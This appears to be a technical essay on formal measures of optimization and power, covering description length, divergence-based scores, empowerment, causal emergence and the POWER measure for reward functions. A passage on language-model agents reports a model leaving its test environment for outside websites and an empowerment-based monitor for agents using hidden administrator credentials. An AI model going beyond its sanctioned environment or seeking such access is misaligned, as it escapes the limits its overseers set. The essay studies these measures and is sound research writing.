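The researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, got to bits through data compression. An efficient code uses short strings for common messages and long ones for rare messages. In Morse code, E is a single dot and Q takes four symbols. The best code for a distribution $q$ spends about $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits on outcome $x$. The construction turns a utility function into such a distribution (here with base 2 in place of the original's $e$, to get bits):

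$$q_u(x)=\frac{2^{u(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y 2^{u(y)}.$$

Outcome $x$ then has a code length of $\log_2 Z-u(x)$. If an action leads to a distribution $P$ over outcomes, its expected code length is

$$-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 q_u(x)=\log_2 Z-E_P[u].$$

Since $Z$ is the same for every action, the action with the highest expected utility is also the one with the shortest expected code. For someone who wants a house, the code has short descriptions for sites with houses and long ones for sites with piles of lumber, so building the house shortens the description of the site.

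For utilities 0, 3 and 4, the weights $2^u$ are 1, 8 and 16. Normalizing them gives probabilities of 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64, and code lengths of 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The certain middle outcome has a code length of 1.64 bits, and the coin toss between worst and best averages 2.64 bits. The option with higher expected utility has the shorter code length, and the difference of 1 bit equals the difference in expected utility.

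Expected code length is also the entropy of $P$ plus the KL divergence of $P$ from $q_u$. You can therefore think of a utility maximizer as making the world both predictable and similar to $q_u$. In the example, both options happen to have a divergence of 1.64 bits, and the coin toss has a longer expected code length only because of its 1 bit of entropy.

The link between utility and information is older than Wentworth's post. *A conversion between utility and information* (2009) equates reward with negative information content, so that surprises count as losses. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, derive a similar law from axioms. They assume that a decision-maker gives more desirable events higher probability, that the utility gained from an event depends only on its probability, and that the gain from $A$ and $B$ together is the gain from $A$ plus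 the further gain from $B$ given $A$. Since the probability of $A$ and $B$ together is the probability of $A$ times the probability of $B$ given $A$, the gain function must satisfy $f(xy)=f(x)+f(y)$. The only increasing solutions are $f(p)=\alpha\log p$ with $\alpha$ positive. The axioms leave $\alpha$ free, so they don't supply a unit either.

### Trading the base measure for the goal

The formula for $q_u$ contains an implicit base measure, because the sum $Z$ counts every outcome once. If a system is indifferent between all outcomes, $q_u$ is uniform over whatever list of outcomes we started with. Suppose we split the best outcome in two by also recording whether a lamp is red or green when it occurs. The weights become 1, 8, 16 and 16, the best outcome's total probability rises from 0.64 to 0.78, and every code length grows by 0.71 bits. The gaps between options stay the same because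 their expected utilities haven't changed, but a guaranteed middle outcome is now 2.36 bits away from $q_u$ instead of 1.64.

Counting also fails on infinite lists. If utility is the number of paperclips, the sum $1+2+4+\dots$ is infinite, so there is no distribution $q_u$. johnswentworth proposes leaving the weights unnormalized and using only differences in code length, which stay finite.

To make the choice visible, put a base measure $\mu$ in front, so that $q(x)$ is proportional to $\mu(x)\,2^{u(x)}$. You can then offset any change of base measure by changing the utilities:

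$$\mu(x)\,2^{u(x)}=\nu(x)\,2^{\,u(x)+\log_2(\mu(x)/\nu(x))}.$$

Weighting by $\mu$ with utility $u$ gives the same distribution as weighting by $\nu$ with utility $u+\log_2(\mu/\nu)$, if $\mu$ and $\nu$ assign zero weight to the same outcomes. For continuous outcomes, the ratio of densities $d\mu/d\nu$ replaces $\mu(x)/\nu(x)$.

A system that ends up in three states 4%, 32% and 64% of the time could have a uniform default and utilities of 0, 3 and 4. It could also have no preferences, with those percentages as its default. Or its default could have weights in the ratio 1 : 8 : 64 and its utilities could be 0, 0 and minus 2, so that it spends most of its time in the third state despite disliking it. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching the system for longer can't show which is correct.

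In Ortega and Braun's version, the default comes from earlier preferences. Their decision-maker starts from a default distribution $P_i$, acquires a new utility function $U_*$, and moves to the distribution proportional to $P_i(x)\,e^{U_*(x)/\alpha}$. This new distribution maximizes expected new utility minus $\alpha$ times the KL divergence from $P_i$. $P_i$ is itself the distribution that an older utility function would produce, and the old and new utilities add. A uniform $P_i$ means that the decision-maker had no earlier preferences.

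You can recover both $p$ and $g$ if you can vary how hard the system optimizes while its default stays fixed. Under the multiplying rule from Cross and colleagues, $p(x)\,e^{kg(x)}$, setting the power $k$ to zero gives $p$, and the ratio of the distributions at two known values of $k$ gives $g$ up to a constant. This requires a way to control $k$, or at least to observe the world with the optimization switched off, which again raises the previous section's questions about what "without the system" means.

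### Doubling the utilities doubles the bits

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects that Wentworth's bits are just relabeled utilities. The difference in bits between two actions equals the difference in their expected utilities. Doubling $u$ leaves the preferences unchanged, but it increases the gap between the certain middle outcome and the coin toss from 1 bit to 2, and the best outcome's probability under $q_u$ from 0.64 to 0.80.

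This objection seems decisive against using code length as a measure. It doesn't affect the equivalence itself, and johnswentworth acknowledges that each set of preferences corresponds to a family of distributions, one for every positive scale.

Something other than preferences could fix the scale, though. For Ortega and Braun, $\alpha$ sets the penalty for moving away from the default. The decision-maker nearly always takes the best option when $\alpha$ is close to zero, and barely departs from the default when it is very large. They relate this penalty to physics, where compressing a gas takes work in proportion to the temperature, which gives a conversion rate between energy and information. If a system is really subject to such a penalty, doubling its utilities while holding $\alpha$ fixed changes what it does. The scale then has a physical meaning, but you need to know the default to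 infer it from behaviour.

### Six conditions and what they force

In *Optimisation Measures*, mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel approach the problem from the other end and write down what a good score should do. Their score depends on a default distribution $p$, the distribution $p_a$ that an action leads to, and a utility function $u$, all over a finite set of outcomes. They ask for:

1. Continuity: small changes in $p$, $p_a$ or $u$ make only small changes to the score.
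2. Scale invariance: multiplying $u$ by a positive number changes nothing.
3. Shift invariance: adding a constant to $u$ changes nothing.
4. Zero for no change: an action with the same expected utility as the default scores zero.
5. Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. Convex-linearity: a coin toss between two actions scores the average of their scores, and likewise for other odds.

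They also want the score to be interesting and not weird. They don't define this formally, but they are clear that the score shouldn't just repeat expected utility. But according to their Proposition 1, the six formal conditions more or less force the score to repeat expected utility.

Convex-linearity makes an action's score the average of a number $v(x)$ attached to each outcome. Monotonicity then means that $v$ ranks all gambles exactly as $u$ does. By John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem on expected utility, two functions that do so can differ only in scale and zero point, so $v=cu+d$ with $c$ positive. The default has to score zero, which fixes $d$ and leaves

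$$\mathrm{OP}(p,p_a,u)=c\,\bigl(E_{p_a}[u]-E_p[u]\bigr).$$

The number $c$ can depend on $p$ and $u$. The invariance conditions require only that multiplying $u$ by a positive constant divides $c$ by that constant, and that adding a constant to $u$ leaves $c$ unchanged. So the score is expected utility, with a zero set by the default and a unit that still has to be chosen.

The conditions are consistent only if we exclude utility functions that assign every outcome the same value. Suppose an action beats the default and we scale $u$ down towards zero. Scale invariance keeps the action's score at the same positive value as $u$ shrinks, but when $u$ reaches zero, every action is equally good and must score zero. The score would therefore be discontinuous at $u = 0$.

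Averaged optimization power satisfies scale invariance, shift invariance and convex-linearity, but fails the rest. The coin toss example showed that it violates monotonicity. With the same equal weights on utilities 0, 3 and 4, the default scores 0.72 bits instead of zero. If the worst outcome's utility rises from 0 to 3, the middle outcome's score stays at 0.58 bits until the two tie, then drops to zero.

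The proposition rules out less than the word "impossibility" in the essay's title suggests, because $c$ may vary in complicated ways. For instance, you could divide by the standard deviation of utility under the default, whenever that isn't zero. The certain middle outcome then scores 0.39 and the coin toss −0.20, in units like the effect sizes that medical researchers report. I wouldn't call that score uninteresting, but it is still expected utility, with the base measure now setting the unit as well as the zero. The essay claims only moderately strong evidence that no score can meet all six conditions and also be interesting.

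The conditions are also open to doubt. One commenter imagines someone who wants money and could either take a menial job or get away with robbing somebody at gunpoint. The job pays more, so under monotonicity it scores higher, even if the robbery is much harder to carry out. Someone in the thread replies that we may want to credit only *useful* optimization.

### Garrabrant's alternative

Scott Garrabrant, who also works on the theory of agency, suggested giving up convex-linearity. His idea starts with disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the world from its default, regardless of what anyone wants. The score is the smallest disturbance that would do at least as well as the action did, with KL divergence as the measure of disturbance:

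$$\mathrm{OP}^{+}(p,p_a,u)=\min_{q:\;E_q[u]\,\ge\,E_{p_a}[u]} D(p\,\|\,q).$$

An action doesn't score higher for also changing many things that don't affect utility, because some other $q$ does equally well without those changes. Utilities only determine which distributions do well enough, so changing their scale or zero point doesn't change the measure.

Suppose there are just two outcomes, success and failure, and an action succeeds 80% of the time. If the default success rate is 50%, the action scores

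$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.8}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.2}\approx 0.32\text{ bits}.$$

If the default is 75%, it scores

$$0.75\log_2\frac{0.75}{0.8}+0.25\log_2\frac{0.25}{0.2}\approx 0.01\text{ bits}.$$

The same success rate scores thirty times as high when measured against the lower default. The score can also depend on how finely outcomes are divided. Splitting success into two equally good versions changes nothing if they share its default weight, but resetting a 50% default to uniform over the three outcomes lowers the score from 0.32 bits to 0.07.

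The order of the two distributions in the divergence also matters. A system that always succeeds scores infinitely many bits relative to either default, because $q$ assigns zero probability to failure, which has positive probability under the default. If the order were swapped, the system would score 1 bit relative to the 50% default, the same as its optimization power.

In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, the smallest change to the default weights that matches the expected utility of the certain middle outcome is from a third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, a divergence of 0.14 bits. The coin toss does worse than the default, so its score should be negative. *Optimisation Measures* defines this score as minus the smallest divergence $D(p_a\,\|\,q)$ over all $q$ at least as good as the default, which gives −0.02 bits.

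The essay states that the combined score is strictly monotonic, but it proves this only for gains and says that losses are similar. Strict monotonicity fails for losses. If the three outcomes have default weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the default expected utility is 3.4. Getting the middle outcome for certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores minus 0.74 bits. A gamble with a 30% chance of the worst outcome and a 70% chance of the best has a lower expected utility, 2.8, but a higher score, minus 0.10 bits. A variant sketched in a footnote avoids the problem by using the least divergence from the default needed to do at least as *badly*. It gives minus 0.06 bits for the certain outcome and minus 0.11 for the gamble, which is the right order.

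With that repair, a new default can change every score and turn a gain into a loss, but it can't reverse the order of two actions if it gives every outcome some weight. Such a default can reverse the order under averaged optimization power. Scoring plans against other plans, as *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests, also keeps the order fixed, but it requires a base measure over plans, which Garrabrant's score doesn't.

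### Several steps in a row

Mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel think the most interesting open question is how scores should combine when optimization happens more than once. One candidate rule is that the score for moving the world from $p_1$ to $p_3$ should equal the sum of the scores for moving it from $p_1$ to $p_2$ and from $p_2$ to $p_3$. Among scores that meet the six conditions, this rule requires the unit $c$ to be the same for every default. It therefore rules out the standard deviation under the default as the unit, but still allows the gap between the best and worst utilities, which is sensitive to extreme outcomes.

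Garrabrant's measure is not additive over successive improvements. Raising a success rate from 50% to 65% scores 0.07 bits and raising it from 65% to 80% scores 0.09, for a total of 0.16, but raising it directly from 50% to 80% scores 0.32.

Another candidate requirement is that scores for independent tasks add up, as Shannon required of information from independent events. Suppose two independent tasks are each raised from a 50% to an 80% chance of success, and utility is the number of successes. Garrabrant's measure gives each task 0.32 bits but the pair only 0.58, less than the sum, because the distribution that reaches the same expected number of successes with the smallest divergence makes the tasks succeed or fail together more often than independent tasks would. Swapping the divergence's two arguments gives each task 0.28 bits and the pair 0.56, exactly the sum.

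## Empowerment: maximizing over actions instead of assuming a distribution

The scores in the last two sections need a default distribution that somebody has to supply. Empowerment needs none over actions, because it uses whichever distribution gives the highest score. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 to measure how much an agent's actions could affect what its sensors later register. Let $A$ be the action, $S$ the later sensor reading, and $p(s\mid a)$ the probability of each reading after each action. The mutual information between $A$ and $S$ depends on how often the agent takes each action. Empowerment is the largest value that any choice of frequencies can give:

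$$\mathcal{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S).$$

Information theorists call this maximum the *channel capacity* from $A$ to $S$.

The formula contains no goal. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) presents the measure as a proxy for being prepared. For example, most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Because the formula takes a maximum, it measures what the agent could do, so a driver who turns left at every junction has the same empowerment as one who varies the route.

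The mutual information between actions $A$ and outcomes $S$ equals $H(S)-H(S\mid A)$. In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) interprets this as the variety of the outcomes minus the part that the agent doesn't control. An agent watching television static gets very varied sensor readings but has no empowerment, because the static is equally unpredictable whatever the agent does.

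### Five moves on a grid

If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results distinguishable by the agent's sensor. For example, suppose an agent on an open grid can move north, east, south or west, or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. The five actions lead to five distinguishable results, so the agent's empowerment is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits.

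If the agent gains a second lever that also moves it east, pulling its six levers uniformly at random takes it east a third of the time, and the mutual information falls to 2.25 bits. The capacity is still 2.32 bits, because the agent can split the probability it gave the original east lever between the two. Adding a lever that picks one of the others at random wouldn't change the capacity either. Likewise, the three-button door controller from the first section has a capacity of exactly 1 bit however many copies of each button it has.

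When results are uncertain, the usual way to find the best frequencies is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It starts from any frequencies that give every action some weight. For each action, it computes the KL divergence of that action's results from the average results:

$$d(a)=\sum_s p(s\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(s\mid a')}.$$

The algorithm then multiplies each action's frequency by $2^{d(a)}$, rescales so that the frequencies add up to one, and repeats. This shifts weight from actions that duplicate each other's results to actions with distinctive results. When each of the six levers has frequency 1/6, the divergence is $\log_2 3$ for each east lever and $\log_2 6$ for each of the others. Multiplying by 3 and 6 and rescaling gives 1/10 for each east lever and 1/5 for each of the others. All five results are now equally likely, so the algorithm has finished in one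 step.

It usually takes longer, and the best frequencies don't always make the results equally likely. Suppose an agent can only stay put or pull a lever that moves it east half the time. Doing each equally often gives 0.311 bits, while pulling the lever 40% of the time gives the maximum, 0.322 bits. Mutual information is a concave function of the frequencies, so the algorithm can't get stuck on a lower peak, and the starting frequencies don't affect the final score. The only exception Salge and colleagues note is that an action with a starting frequency of zero stays at zero.

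Over several steps, one can treat each sequence of actions as a single action, but the amount of computation grows quickly. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), which uses Blahut-Arimoto to compute empowerment over future observations, notes that the number of sequences grows as $|A|^n$ for $n$ steps. With five moves available at each step, there are nearly ten million ten-step sequences, but they lead to only 221 positions on the grid.

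### Sensors, horizons and echoes

Capacity doesn't require assuming a distribution over actions, and renaming the actions or sensor readings doesn't change it. But someone still has to choose the sensor, the set of actions, the horizon (how far ahead the sensor is read) and the noise.

The sensor determines the coarse-graining, meaning which outcomes count as different. If it reports only the agent's row, moving east, moving west and staying put give the same reading, and empowerment on the open grid drops to $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. By the data-processing inequality, merging readings can never raise empowerment, but it can change which of two places scores higher. At a T-junction with a wall to the north, the agent has four possible next positions, which gives 2 bits, while in a corridor running north to south it has three, which gives 1.58. With the row sensor, the corridor still scores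 1.58 bits but the T-junction scores only 1, because the sensor detects only whether the agent moved south.

Salge and colleagues recount that Klyubin and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a simulated grid with a box in the middle. An agent that can both see and push the box has more empowerment near it. If the agent can push the box but not see it, its empowerment is the same everywhere. If the box can't be moved, it is an obstacle, and empowerment is lower nearby whether or not the agent can see it.

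Adding to the sensor can inflate empowerment. Suppose the agent on the open grid also has a keypad with a million possible codes and a display that shows the code it typed. If it can type while it moves, its five distinguishable results become five million, and its empowerment rises by about 20 bits to 22.3, even though it can't do anything new on the grid. Capacity counts different sensor readings whether or not the differences matter, so it ignores a duplicate lever, which leads to the same reading as the original, but counts a million useless codes.

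Salge and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the sensor records every action the agent has taken. Each action sequence then produces a different reading, so five-step empowerment is 11.6 bits everywhere in a maze, including dead ends. With a position sensor, it would be at most 5.9 bits, and less near walls. They call the extreme case the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do and perceive everything has no reason to prefer one place to another.

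Empowerment also depends on the horizon. In the middle of a closed three-by-three room, an agent has 2.32 bits of one-step empowerment, compared with 1.58 in a long corridor. Over five steps, it can reach all nine squares of the room and eleven squares of the corridor, so its empowerment is higher in the corridor, at 3.46 bits compared with 3.17. Over a hundred steps in a maze of a hundred connected squares, every starting point has about the same empowerment, because the agent can get from any square to any other.

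Empowerment can also depend on a distribution over states of the world if the agent doesn't know which state it is in. Suppose a two-way switch opens a door when up on even days and when down on odd days. On any given day, the switch gives its user 1 bit of empowerment. If even and odd days are equally common and the user doesn't know the date, averaging over days before taking the maximum gives 0 bits, since up and down each open the door half the time. Salge and colleagues report the general result that empowerment computed without knowing the state can't exceed the average over known states.

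Once the modeler has chosen the sensor, horizon and noise, empowerment determines how many options the driver from the first section has. Two roads that soon rejoin count as one option if the sensor reads the car's position after they meet. Driving at 51 km/h counts as a separate option from driving at 50 km/h only if the sensor can detect the difference.

### Continuous actions and the noise floor

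With continuous actions and no noise, the last of those conditions always holds, and empowerment is typically infinite. Salge and colleagues point out that a single real number can store unlimited information, so an agent that can set and read one exactly can produce an unlimited number of distinguishable results.

Grouping the readings into bins makes the score finite but can create artificial differences. In their example, an agent on a line moves 0.2 units per step and a program rounds its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.5, it can reach positions that round to 1 and to 2. At 1.0, every position it can reach rounds to 1. The agent therefore seems more empowered at 1.5, although the line is the same everywhere. Shifting the bins by half a unit would make it seem more empowered at 1.0 instead.

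The alternative is to assume some noise. Suppose the sensor reads the action plus Gaussian noise with variance $N$, and the average squared size of the action can be at most $P$, which engineers call the power. The capacity is then

$$\mathcal{E}=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{P}{N}\right).$$

If $P/N=15$, the agent's capacity is 2 bits. Halving the amplitude of the noise divides its variance by four, so $P/N$ becomes 60 and the capacity rises to 2.97 bits. Switching from metres to centimetres changes the entropy of a continuous variable, but it leaves capacity the same because it multiplies $P$ and $N$ by the same factor. However, the noise level and the action budget now play the role of a base measure, since together they determine how many settings count as different.

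It would matter less if changing the noise moved all scores up or down together. It doesn't. Suppose that in one state the agent controls a single quantity, and its pushes have double the usual effect. In another state it controls two quantities with the usual effect and has to divide its power between them. Their capacities are

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{4P}{N}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad \log_2\!\left(1+\frac{P}{2N}\right).$$

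At $P/N=4$, the first state has higher empowerment, 2.04 bits to 1.58. Halving the noise amplitude raises $P/N$ to 16, and the second state then has higher empowerment, 3.17 bits to 3.01. Salge and colleagues found a similar reversal in a simulated pendulum. With a small power budget, an empowerment-maximizing controller swung the pendulum up and balanced it. With larger budgets, a region of high empowerment appeared around the hanging position, and the controller could stay there.

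The form of the budget is also a choice. A limit on the average squared size of actions makes the mathematics tractable, but Salge and colleagues think a fixed range, such as an acceleration between −4 and +10 m/s², would suit a robot better.

Researchers still have to make these choices. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) compute empowerment for groups of simulated agents. They add Gaussian noise to each agent's sensor for realism and to keep the capacity finite. They also set a power budget, a horizon and which parts of the future state the sensor registers. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise, so its score also depends on their power budgets.

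In one experiment, 125 agents move at constant speed. Each tends to align with its neighbours and senses only its own heading. When every agent acts to increase its own empowerment, the flock splits into two streams going in opposite directions. Earlier simulated agents, which tried to maximize the number of different views they could reach, flocked together instead. Shah and colleagues conclude that the choice of sensor matters. The earlier agents also had different actions and a different objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the sensor's effect, but the grid examples support the same conclusion.

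### Effective information puts the uniform distribution back

*Effective information* is closely related to empowerment but takes no maximum. It is the mutual information between a system's present state and its next state when an experimenter sets the present state uniformly at random. In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) uses it to argue for *causal emergence*, meaning that a coarse description of a system can carry more causal information than a fully detailed one.

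Hoel's simplest example has eight states. Each of the first seven is equally likely to lead to any of those seven, and the eighth always leads to itself. The effective information is 0.54 bits (Hoel gives 0.55). If we merge the first seven states into one, each of the two resulting states always leads to itself and the effective information is 1 bit, so the coarse description seems to have gained almost half a bit.

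The gain comes entirely from resetting the reference distribution to uniform after the merge. A uniform distribution puts 1/8 on the last of eight states, but 1/2 on it when there are only two. If we instead carry the original distribution over to the merged states, as 7/8 and 1/8, the mutual information stays at 0.54 bits. The capacity is 1 bit in both descriptions, since an experimenter working with all eight states can choose the last state half the time. Likewise, merging the two east levers and returning to a uniform distribution raises the mutual information slightly, from 2.25 bits to 2.32.

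Hoel treats coarse descriptions as codes that make better use of a channel, and argues that as the choice of descriptions widens, the best effective information approaches the channel capacity. This seems a fair account of the mathematics. It also means that the detailed description had lower effective information because of a poor input distribution, not because it lacked causal information.

*Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique of Hoel's theory, objects that the uniform distribution is an artificial addition to the system. The distribution enters a second time when states are merged, because setting a merged state means setting each of its members equally often. The critique's example is total cholesterol, which consists of two kinds that may have opposite effects on heart disease. The effect of raising the total depends on the mix, and Hoel's rule would in effect assume half of each.

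Hoel's theory can also merge states that behave differently. In another of his eight-state examples, the first state never leads to the sixth or seventh, while the fourth leads to one of them with probability 3/7. Merging the first seven states still gives the highest effective information, 1 bit compared with 0.81 without merging. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) reports the related criticism that the theory puts too few constraints on coarse-graining. With some groupings, merging states before running the system forward gives a different result from merging them afterward.

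In reply, *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) shows that the effect also appears for other measures and other distributions over interventions. It does not appear for overall effective information when the interventions follow the frequencies at which the system visits its states, a case that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had raised as a possible objection. The data-processing inequality explains this exception, since merging states also merges their observed frequencies and the distribution is not reset afterward.

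According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), some later versions of the theory also require the merged states to predict the detailed ones to a prescribed accuracy. This rules out some groupings, but someone has to set the accuracy threshold. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) still resets the reference at each scale of description, giving every merged state equal probability.

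### The reference that capacity chooses

Capacity has a reference distribution over outcomes too, but it computes the reference from the channel. A classical theorem states that

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;S)=\min_{q}\,\max_{a}\, D\big(p(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,q\big).$$

On the right-hand side, we take a distribution $q$ over sensor readings and find the action whose results diverge most from it. Capacity is the minimum of this largest divergence over all choices of $q$. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) describes capacity as the radius of a family of distributions, with the $q$ that achieves this minimum at the centre.

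For the lever that works half the time, the centre gives probability 1/5 to moving and 4/5 to staying put. Staying put for certain has a divergence of $\log_2(5/4)=0.322$ bits from the centre. Pulling the lever has a divergence of $\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{0.5}{0.2}+\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac{0.5}{0.8}$, which is also 0.322 bits. Every action with a nonzero best frequency is the same distance from the centre, and no other action is further away.

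The theorem comes from data compression, where $q$ stands for a code and the divergence is the number of extra bits it uses compared with the ideal code for the true source. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) credits Robert Gallager with proving that the smallest worst-case number of extra bits equals the capacity. Neri Merhav and Meir Feder later showed that every code needs nearly this many extra bits or more for most individual sources, where "most" is measured by the weights that achieve capacity.

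This reference doesn't depend on anyone's choice of variables, but it does depend on the available actions. If the agent gets a new lever that always moves it east, the centre shifts to a probability of 1/2 for each result and the capacity rises to 1 bit.

Even when actions are continuous, the best input distribution can use only a finite number of them. Suppose an agent can choose the bias of a coin, and its sensor registers one toss. Its best distribution uses only the two extreme biases, always heads and always tails, half the time each, which gives 1 bit of empowerment. Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, show that with more tosses the best distribution nearly always still uses a finite number of biases. As the number of tosses grows, the distribution uses more biases, spaced more closely together,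 and in the limit it approaches a smooth distribution called *Jeffreys prior*.

The Jeffreys prior gives each setting a density proportional to the square root of its Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of sensor readings changes with the setting. For the coin, it puts a third of the weight on biases below 1/4, a third on those between 1/4 and 3/4, and a third on those above 3/4. It gives the same probabilities whichever variable describes the settings, unlike the principle of indifference in the cube factory example.

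But Jeffreys prior depends on the measuring instrument. If someone measures the cubes with a ruler that has the same error at every length, the prior is uniform over side length, and half the cubes are small. If they use a tank that has the same error at every volume, the prior is uniform over volume, and an eighth of the cubes are small. For an agent, the instrument is its sensor, so the question of which variable is uniform at least has a factual answer.

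The limit of many observations can also mislead. *A scaling law from discrete to continuous solutions of channel capacity problems* (Abbott and Machta, 2017) shows that capacity grows as the logarithm of the range of settings, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Repeating the observation four times is equivalent to halving the noise amplitude, so it adds about one bit. But Jeffreys prior stays the same even when there are few observations, and it gives weight to differences that the sensor can't detect.

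Mattingly and colleagues illustrate this with one main control and several minor ones. The main control has a range of fifty standard deviations. The minor controls have a combined effect of at most about one standard deviation, which shrinks to zero as the main control approaches zero. With nine minor controls, Jeffreys prior puts 99.9% of the weight on the upper half of the main control's range. The distribution that maximizes information from a single observation is almost unaffected by the minor controls and weights both ends of the main range alike.

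### Language-model agents

A language-model agent reads and writes text, so it has no obvious sensor and an enormous number of possible actions. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) makes the measure workable by dropping the maximum. It defines *effective empowerment* as the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state when the agent follows its own policy, averaged over the states it visits.

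This brings back a distribution over actions. An agent that always did the same thing in the same state would score zero, however much it achieved. In the experiments, prompts with varied goals made the actions vary, so the mix of goals affects the score even though goals don't appear in the formula. If the goals on an open grid send the agent in each of four directions equally often, its next move scores 2 bits. If nine goals in ten lie to the east and the rest are split evenly among the other three directions, the same move scores 0.63 bits.

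Song and colleagues also had to choose an outcome variable. They use the text that the agent observes after a random number of further steps, with later times less likely. Counting each string as a separate outcome would make "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" two different results. Their estimator, EELMA, coarse-grains the text by using a language model to convert it into vectors, so that descriptions with similar meanings end up close together. When they paraphrased the observations in a small grid game, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits per state, compared with 0.05 for EELMA.

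In games where the true empowerment could be computed, EELMA's estimates tracked it well, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. In tests of four models from 2024 and 2025 on realistic websites, estimated empowerment correlated strongly with reward on three of the four kinds of website, but had no clear relation to it on shopping sites. The rank correlation across all the websites was only 0.39, though simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, did worse.

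The failures resemble the keypad with the echoing display. In a customer-service test that all the models nearly always failed, the smaller ones invented many different invalid commands and got many different error messages back. Because the messages depended on the commands, the smaller models got higher empowerment scores. On the Reddit tasks, a model called Qwen left the test environment for outside websites in 40% of its runs. The variety of pages it found there raised its empowerment score even though it failed the tasks.

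The same estimator did pick out an event relevant to safety monitoring. Song and colleagues hid an administrator's login details on a website and gave no reward for finding them. Typing valid details scored 0.27 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.09 (true mutual information can't be negative, but the approximation can). A monitor using only this score couldn't tell an agent that had gained administrator access from one collecting error messages.

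*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses the human's empowerment as the training objective for a coding assistant. It uses a language model's uncertainty about upcoming text to find the points where the human has a real decision to make, and trains the assistant to help the human reach them. Which decisions count therefore depends on the language model's predictions, and a model that predicted the programmer's habits better would find fewer of them.

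## POWER: averaging over possible reward functions

Empowerment counts the results an agent can bring about without asking what any of them is worth. POWER is a measure of how well the agent could do, on average, if someone picked its goal at random. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it for Markov decision processes with finitely many states and a reward function $R$ over those states. The POWER of a state $s$ is

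$$\mathrm{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;E_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

The base measure is $D$, a probability distribution over reward functions. For each reward function $R$, the optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can collect starting from $s$. The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a patient agent has a $\gamma$ close to 1. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so at $\gamma=0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

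The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already at $s$ and can't change the reward it gets there. The weights on later rewards, $\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$, add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step, with later steps weighted less. Doubling every reward still doubles POWER, so its value means little unless $D$ fixes the scale of the rewards.

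POWER is calculated using the best policy for each goal, which can overstate the agent's power. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone who buys a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version that uses the best policy the agent knows about.

### A junction with four destinations

Suppose an agent stands at a junction. Going left takes it to a state $L$, where it stays forever. Going right takes it to a hub, from which it can move to $X$, $Y$ or $Z$. It then stays forever in the state it picks. Under $D$, let each state's reward be independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

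If the agent is very patient, only the reward of its final state matters. Each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. The POWER of $L$ is 1/2, the expected value of one uniform draw. The POWER of the hub is also 3/4, but this is an average reward, the expected maximum of three uniform draws. For $n$ draws, the expected maximum is $n/(n+1)$.

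For a less patient agent, the hub's own reward matters too. Going right is worth $(1-\gamma)R(\text{hub})+\gamma\max(R(X),R(Y),R(Z))$ per step, and it beats $L$ with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\gamma}{4}$. The probability is close to 1/2 for an agent that cares only about the next step, and it rises towards 3/4 as the agent becomes more patient.

These values depend on $D$. If the *square* of each reward is uniform, as in the first section, the POWER of $L$ rises to 2/3 and that of the hub to 6/7. A patient agent still goes right with probability 3/4, because each of four independent draws from the same continuous distribution is equally likely to be the largest. But if $D$ gives $L$ a reward of 1 and every other state 0, $L$ has a POWER of 1, the hub has 0, and the agent always goes left. Turner and colleagues point out that a suitable $D$ can even give maximal POWER to a state in which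 the agent is shut down.

The more serious trouble comes from the list of states. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are the same room with a lamp that the agent can set to one of three colours. Someone who ignores the lamp will list one final state on the right. Or suppose $L$ is a switched-off computer, and the agent can leave any one of nine digits on a mechanical display as it shuts down. Someone who records the digit will list nine final states on the left. Drawing independent uniform rewards for each list gives:

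| Final states | Right is optimal | POWER after going left | POWER of the hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 left, 3 right | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
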